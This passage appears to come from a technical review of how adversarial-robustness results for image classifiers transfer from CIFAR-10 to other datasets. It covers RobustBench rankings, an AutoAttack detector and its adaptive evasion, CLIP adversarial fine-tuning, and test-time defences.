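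The other studies suggest that a coarse dataset of large photographs is a better guide for choosing ε and a method than one of thumbnails. With frozen features, using the best ε for CIFAR-10, 3, would have greatly reduced accuracy on Birdsnap, while using the best value for Caltech-256, 0.05, would have reduced it by about one point. In ordinary fine-tuning, the ranking of the seven methods on Caltech-256 was also closer to their rankings on the bird and dog datasets than the ranking on CIFAR-10 was.

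None of these studies fully controls for images per class. Subramanya and Pirsiavash come closest, but they equalised image counts only for the new classes, and the data used to train the features differed in size. Li and colleagues, Salman and colleagues and the 2025 guide all used each dataset at its original size.

The control would be fairly easy to run. Caltech-256 has at least 80 photographs of every class, so one could compare 37 of its dissimilar classes with the 37 pet breeds, using 60 training photographs per class for both. With the same pretrained networks, input size and training attack, any difference in robust accuracy would come mainly from the classes. Repeating the comparison with 30 and 15 photographs per class would show whether having less training data lowers robust accuracy more when the classes look alike.

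## Whether results on CIFAR-10 predict results elsewhere

Researchers usually test a new defence on CIFAR-10 first, because training on small images takes little computation. The robust accuracy a defence reaches on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to other tasks, such as classifying birds. The ranking of defences carries over fairly well between similar datasets. Most general lessons, such as that extra training images help, also hold on other datasets, but the size of the effect differs.

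### Levels of robust accuracy

RobustBench ranks defences separately for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and colleagues publish most of the ranked networks in a collection called the Model Zoo. The figures below come from the Model Zoo as of 31 March 2025, when it was last updated according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Newer defences may have overtaken these networks.

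The tables below also give the share of clean accuracy that each network retains under attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or 1 − ASR).

*Beyond Accuracy* makes the same division in its comparison of 326 ImageNet models, so that a model with low clean accuracy doesn't look fragile for that reason alone. These are the most robust networks in the Model Zoo:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share retained |
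|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% | 76% |

(A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, and Swin is a transformer.)

The leading model on CIFAR-100 is trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model. The same method and architecture reach 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 28 points more than on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have the same image size and perturbation budget, so the whole gap comes from the classes and the number of images per class. Lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 accounts for part of the gap, but the share of clean accuracy retained under attack is also lower, at 57% compared with 76% on CIFAR-10.

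ImageNet looks almost as easy as CIFAR-10 in this table only because its customary budget is half as large. At 8/255, the ImageNet network that Singh and colleagues tested at several budgets kept only 30.4% accuracy, which is below the CIFAR-100 leader. (They had trained it for 4/255, so a network trained for the larger budget might do better.)

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a poor predictor of robust accuracy even on CIFAR-100. It is no better a predictor for fine-grained photographs, since even Nakka and Salzmann's baselines for birds and cars differed by 34 points.

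### Whether defences keep their rank

Rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can be compared fairly cleanly because 28 networks in the Model Zoo appear on both lists with the same method and architecture. This count excludes one method whose several versions are hard to match. The Spearman rank correlation between the networks' robust accuracies on the two datasets is 0.86, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The best and second-best networks are the same on both datasets, and so are the four worst.

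Most of the disagreement comes from the three XCiT networks, the only transformers among the 28. The smallest ranks 24th on CIFAR-10 but 11th on CIFAR-100. Without the XCiTs, the correlation rises to 0.94. So CIFAR-10 rankings predict CIFAR-100 rankings well for networks of the same type, but much less well when the architecture differs.

There is much less evidence on whether CIFAR-10 results predict ImageNet results, because few methods appear on both lists. The table gives the rank of each method's best entry, not counting the reference networks, which had ordinary training.

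| Method | CIFAR-10 (of 75) | CIFAR-100 (of 38) | ImageNet (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robust Principles, a set of design rules for convolutional networks | 4 | – | 17 |
| MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Data filtering during adversarial training | 37 | 21 | 22 |
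| XCiT | 43 | 9 | 19 |
| ResNet-50 from the Robustness library | 71 | – | 27 |
| Single-step training by Wong and colleagues | 74 | – | 28 |

Defences rank in a similar order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the old, simple methods near the bottom of both lists. But the top methods are a weak test of whether a defence transfers. Much of MixedNUTS's rank comes from an already robust network that it contains.

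The same seems true of MeanSparse. On each of the three lists, another network with the same underlying architecture has almost the same clean accuracy as the MeanSparse network and a robust accuracy 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. If MeanSparse started from those networks, its rank reflects how good they were, and the method did not improve the robust accuracy RobustBench reports.

Most of the other leading methods appear on only one kind of dataset. The two most robust ImageNet entries have no counterpart on the CIFAR lists, and the CIFAR-10 leader has none on ImageNet. Researchers choose where to submit a defence and presumably favour datasets where it does well, so the few methods on both lists may transfer better than a typical method.

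CIFAR-10 results would have been a bad guide to choosing an architecture for ImageNet. The top 42 entries on CIFAR-10 are all convolutional, most of them WideResNets, and the first transformer ranks 43rd. On ImageNet, the top four entries all use Swin transformers, and the top 16 are all Swins, other vision transformers or convolutional ConvNeXts. The best WideResNet variant ranks 17th, nearly 11 points behind the leader.

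Transformers may need many training images to do well, and ImageNet has 26 times as many as CIFAR-10. If so, a small bird dataset could resemble CIFAR-10 in having too few, even though its photographs are large. Pretraining on ImageNet makes up for some of the shortage. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared only pretrained networks, and the best overall was a ConvNeXt, an architecture missing from the CIFAR-10 list.

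### Extra data, larger networks and clean accuracy

The Model Zoo also includes versions of the same method that differ in only one respect, so researchers can check whether general lessons hold on more than one dataset.

Extra training images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.1% to 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 36.9% on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller in percentage points (6.9 against 8.7) but larger relative to the starting accuracy (23% against 15%).

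This lesson is about images used in adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* compared ImageNet models trained on the standard 1,000 classes with models trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. Training on the larger dataset improved nearly every property the paper measured, including clean accuracy and resistance to ordinary image corruptions, but it made transformers less robust to adversarial attacks. Pretraining a transformer on more photographs therefore doesn't necessarily make it a more robust starting point.

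Larger networks help on all three datasets, and most on ImageNet. XCiT is the best example, because the same two sizes appear on every list:

| Robust accuracy | XCiT-S12 (smaller) | XCiT-L12 (larger) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.1% | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.2% | 35.1% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 41.8% | 47.6% | 5.8 |

Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 might conclude that the larger XCiT isn't worth the additional computation. With convolutional networks, the gain from a larger model depends less on the dataset. For the method that uses generated images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 gained 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on CIFAR-100.

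Adversarial training now causes almost no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-28-10 has 94.8% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 92.4% with adversarial training on generated images. An early robust network trained with TRADES had 84.9%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 still loses about 12 points, even though it is trained against perturbations half as large. Large amounts of additional data seem to have removed most of the loss on CIFAR-10, so a loss this small should not be expected on a dataset with 30 photographs per class.

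*Beyond Accuracy* also found that adversarial training on ImageNet makes accuracy and confidence vary more across classes. On fine-grained data, the average clean accuracy could therefore hide a larger loss for the species that are hardest to tell apart.

Compared with the most robust single network of the same type as its robust half, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on ImageNet. It loses about one point of robust accuracy on each dataset.

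### Attacks that a detector can spot

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can spot almost every image it produces. It also argues that CIFAR-10 results generalise poorly to larger images, because gradient-based attacks become even easier to detect as the images grow.

The detector uses a Fourier transform to split each colour channel into waves of different widths, called spatial frequencies, and keeps only the strength of each wave. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones. Logistic regression did worse than the random forest in most of the AutoAttack tests on pixels. Another version of the detector does the same with the network's internal feature maps instead of the pixels.

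AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the network every time on the datasets below, so an attack succeeds whenever the detector misses it. The false alarms are calculated from the published F1 scores by assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked test images, an assumption that fits the paper's other figures.

| Dataset and image side | Missed, pixel detector | False alarms, pixel detector | Missed, feature-map detector |
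|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 0.0% | 8% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 11.0% | 34% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 4.3% | 39% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.7% | 33% | 0.3% |

The pixel detector misses fewer attacks on larger ImageNet images, but it also rejects about a third of the clean ones, which would make it useless in most applications. The feature-map detector is far better, rejecting about 3% of clean images at 128 pixels. It was already almost perfect at 32 pixels, so it shows no benefit from larger images on ImageNet.

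The effect of image size can reverse at smaller budgets. The paper's CelebA-HQ networks classify hair colour. The next table shows the share of AutoAttack's attempts that succeeded and, after the slash, the share that succeeded undetected by the pixel detector.

| ℓ∞ budget | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100 / 22% | 100 / 3% | 100 / 0% |
| 4/255 | 99 / 37% | 100 / 40% | 100 / 23% |
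| 2/255 | 68 / 35% | 99 / 46% | 100 / 54% |
| 1/255 | 28 / 15% | 70 / 34% | 98 / 53% |
| 0.5/255 | 11 / 6% | 28 / 15% | 62 / 33% |

(The published table has the 128-pixel rows for 8/255 and 4/255 the wrong way round, as a comparison with the paper's main results shows.)

Larger images help the defender against perturbations of 8/255, because the detector catches almost all of them, but help the attacker at 2/255 and below. For these smaller perturbations, the detector does little better than chance, and the attack fools the network much more often at 128 pixels than at 32. Even with the feature-map detector, undetected successful attacks at 1/255 rise from 13% to 41% as image size increases.

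These success rates are also useful evidence on image size, because the photographs and the four hair colours stay the same as the size changes. In these networks, which had no adversarial training, attacks with a fixed ℓ∞ budget were more effective on larger images, as in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

Detectability differs from robust accuracy, which measures whether any change within the budget makes the classifier fail. The detector's miss rate depends on which of those changes a particular attack selects, and AutoAttack is not designed to evade detection. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner both fooled the 128-pixel ImageNet network every time, but the pixel detector missed 52% of DeepFool's images and 41% of Carlini–Wagner's.

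An attacker who knows about the detector can also include it in the attack. If D is the detector's score for "attacked", the attacker would look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda D(x+\delta),$$

where λ sets how much weight to put on staying hidden. This works directly with logistic regression, because the Fourier transform and the regression both have usable gradients. A random forest does not, but the attacker can train a smooth substitute for it or query it repeatedly. A detection rate against standard AutoAttack therefore says little about an adaptive attacker. Croce and colleagues likewise invite adaptive attacks on the networks they rank, especially where AutoAttack warns that it may be overestimating robustness.

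The complaint that 8/255 is too strong makes sense for the undefended networks in these experiments, since AutoAttack already fooled 94% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. But comparing defences requires an attack strong enough to separate good ones from better ones, and at 8/255 the robust accuracy of the Model Zoo's CIFAR-10 defences ranges from 41% to 74%. Croce and colleagues also give reasons unrelated to undetected attacks for studying robustness to small pixel changes, such as better transfer to new datasets and more interpretable features.

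The experiments don't test whether rankings carry over, because they compare attacks only on ordinary networks, not adversarially trained ones. A robust network might even make detection easier, since the attacker has to make larger changes to fool it.

### One CLIP network on many datasets

CLIP allows a more controlled comparison between datasets. It turns an image into a list of features, does the same for a sentence such as "This is a photo of a cat" for each class, and picks the sentence whose features are most similar to the image's. A new dataset only requires new sentences, so the network, input size and attack budget can stay the same for CIFAR-10 and an aircraft dataset.

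In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked CLIP with 100-step PGD at 1/255. They compared two adversarial training methods, TeCoA and their own MMCoA. TeCoA brings the features of an attacked image closer to those of the sentence for its correct class. MMCoA also trains on attacked sentences, in which a language model has replaced a word, usually the class name.

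In one experiment, CLIP was fine-tuned separately on each of four datasets. The table shows the results for TeCoA. The share retained is calculated from the two accuracies before it.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, image attack | Share retained | Robust accuracy, image and text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.9% | 85.1% | 89% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.0% | 60.7% | 76% | 44.3% |
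| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 66.3% | 49.0% | 74% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 63.3% | 41.5% | 66% | 12.0% |

Robust accuracy under the image attack halves from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but the share of clean accuracy retained falls by only a quarter. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and images twice as wide, with the same number of training images per class. Robust accuracy is 12 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet, but the share retained is almost the same, so most of the drop comes from lower clean accuracy rather than greater fragility.

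Each CIFAR image is enlarged to 224 pixels for CLIP's encoder, so the datasets still differ in how much detail their images contain.

The better defence on CIFAR-10 is not always the better one on ImageNet. Under the image attack, TeCoA has slightly higher robust accuracy than MMCoA on CIFAR-10 (85.1% against 84.6%) and CIFAR-100 (60.7% against 59.5%), but MMCoA leads by about five points on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

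Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to the number of classes, but the training settings could matter as much. When they trained with only the image half of MMCoA's loss, which is essentially TeCoA's loss, robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 22.1%, compared with 49.0% for their TeCoA network. If nearly the same loss can give such different results, a five-point lead isn't firm evidence that one method is better.

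Another weakness is that each PGD step is as large as the whole budget, so an attack that starts from the unaltered image can only move a pixel value between three levels. AutoAttack would probably find more errors and would be a useful check on one odd result. CLIP kept 63.9% accuracy under attack after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but only 6.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

### From CIFAR-10 to pets, flowers and aircraft

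In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet only and tested it on 14 other datasets without further training. These datasets covered pet breeds, flowers and aircraft, among other subjects, but not cars. The next table gives the results for TeCoA under the combined attack on image and text.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
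| STL-10 | 10 | 93.5% | 78.2% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 78.3% | 54.4% | 69% |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 80.3% | 36.5% | 45% |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 9% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 81.8% | 12.4% | 15% |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 51.2% | 2.6% | 5% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 13.9% | 2.6% | 18% |

Robust accuracy is almost the same for flowers and aircraft, but for different reasons. The network correctly classifies half of the flowers without an attack, and the attack makes it misclassify nearly all of those. It correctly classifies few of the aircraft even without an attack, but a larger share of those stay correct under attack. That share is also larger for aircraft than for pets, but it is hard to interpret when clean accuracy is so low. The few aircraft the network gets right may be the easiest ones, and random guessing among 100 classes would score 1%.

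Under attack, the network retains 15% of its clean accuracy on the pets dataset, compared with 69% on CIFAR-10, even though its clean accuracy is slightly higher on the pets. Similarity between classes may not explain this difference, because the network retains even less on Caltech-256, whose classes are mostly dissimilar.

The likely reason is the text part of the attack, which Zhou and colleagues found grows stronger with the number of classes. In the table for the four fine-tuned networks, adding the text attack lowers accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10, 16 on CIFAR-100 and about 29 on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. Replacing the name of a dog breed may also confuse CLIP more than replacing the word "truck". These results therefore can't show how much the similarity of the photographs matters. The text attack is also irrelevant to many uses of a bird or car classifier, since the owner writes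 the class names and an attacker can usually change only the image.

STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are a fairer comparison because both have ten classes with nearly the same names, so the text attack should affect them about equally. The network retains more of its accuracy on STL-10, whose original images are more detailed (96 pixels wide instead of 32). The network's fine-tuning on ImageNet, the source of STL-10's images, could explain this difference, although the original CLIP, without that fine-tuning, also retained more on STL-10 (25%) than on CIFAR-10 (12%).

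Robustness improves much more on CIFAR-10 than on the fine-grained datasets. Compared with the original CLIP, TeCoA raised robust accuracy under the combined attack by 44 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 6.5 on pets and less than 2 on flowers and aircraft.

The ranking of the defences changes as well. MMCoA beats TeCoA on all six general datasets that Zhou and colleagues tested, including CIFAR-10. On the eight they call fine-grained, a broad group that includes textures and satellite images, each method wins four. TeCoA leads by less than one point on flowers and aircraft, so the methods are better described as equally poor there.

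Clean accuracy shows the clearest reversal. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP was more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than after TeCoA, by 82.6% to 78.3%. On the fine-grained datasets, TeCoA was more accurate:

| Clean accuracy | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet | TeCoA on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 87.4% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Oxford Flowers | 65.7% | 38.2% | 51.2% |
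| FGVC-Aircraft | 20.0% | 5.6% | 13.9% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning made CLIP worse than it was originally, so this doesn't mean that robustness improves fine-grained recognition. TeCoA may have changed the network less. Zhou and colleagues tuned TeCoA's learning rate separately, and a lower rate would preserve more of what CLIP had learned about flowers and aircraft.

They also conclude that clean and robust accuracy can rise together when CLIP is trained and tested on the same dataset. This is true relative to the original CLIP, which was not trained on the dataset. But compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TeCoA lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5.2 on CIFAR-100, 12.7 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.3 on ImageNet. The only exception is MMCoA on ImageNet, which gained 3.2 points.

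### Defences that adapt to the test images

Some defences leave the trained network unchanged and alter how it classifies at test time. Their results are harder to apply to other datasets and harder to trust. To keep its comparisons reliable, RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

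Wang's proposed add-on, based on the nearest-centre rule, shows the difficulty. Each class centre, or prototype, combines a long-term average from the training data with an average over the current batch of images, grouped by the original classifier's predicted labels. A small change to an image can switch one of those labels and shift the prototypes abruptly, which makes the gradients unreliable for an attacker.

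Wang acknowledges that a standard test would give a false sense of security, and therefore proposes one that computes attacks on several substitute models, including the original classifier, and adds AutoAttack. Wang reports that, under this test, the add-on improves existing robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. High robust accuracy on any dataset is weak evidence that a test-time defence works if the defence was tested only against attacks computed on the undefended network.

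The number of classes could matter even if the test is sound. A batch of 256 images contains about 26 per class on CIFAR-10, but only one or two per class on a dataset of 200 bird species. An average over so few photographs is a noisy prototype, and if the original classifier confuses two sparrow species, their photographs end up in each other's averages. Wang also notes that distance-based classifiers generally fall behind ordinary ones as the number of classes grows, and that one such method lost much of its accuracy on CIFAR-100.
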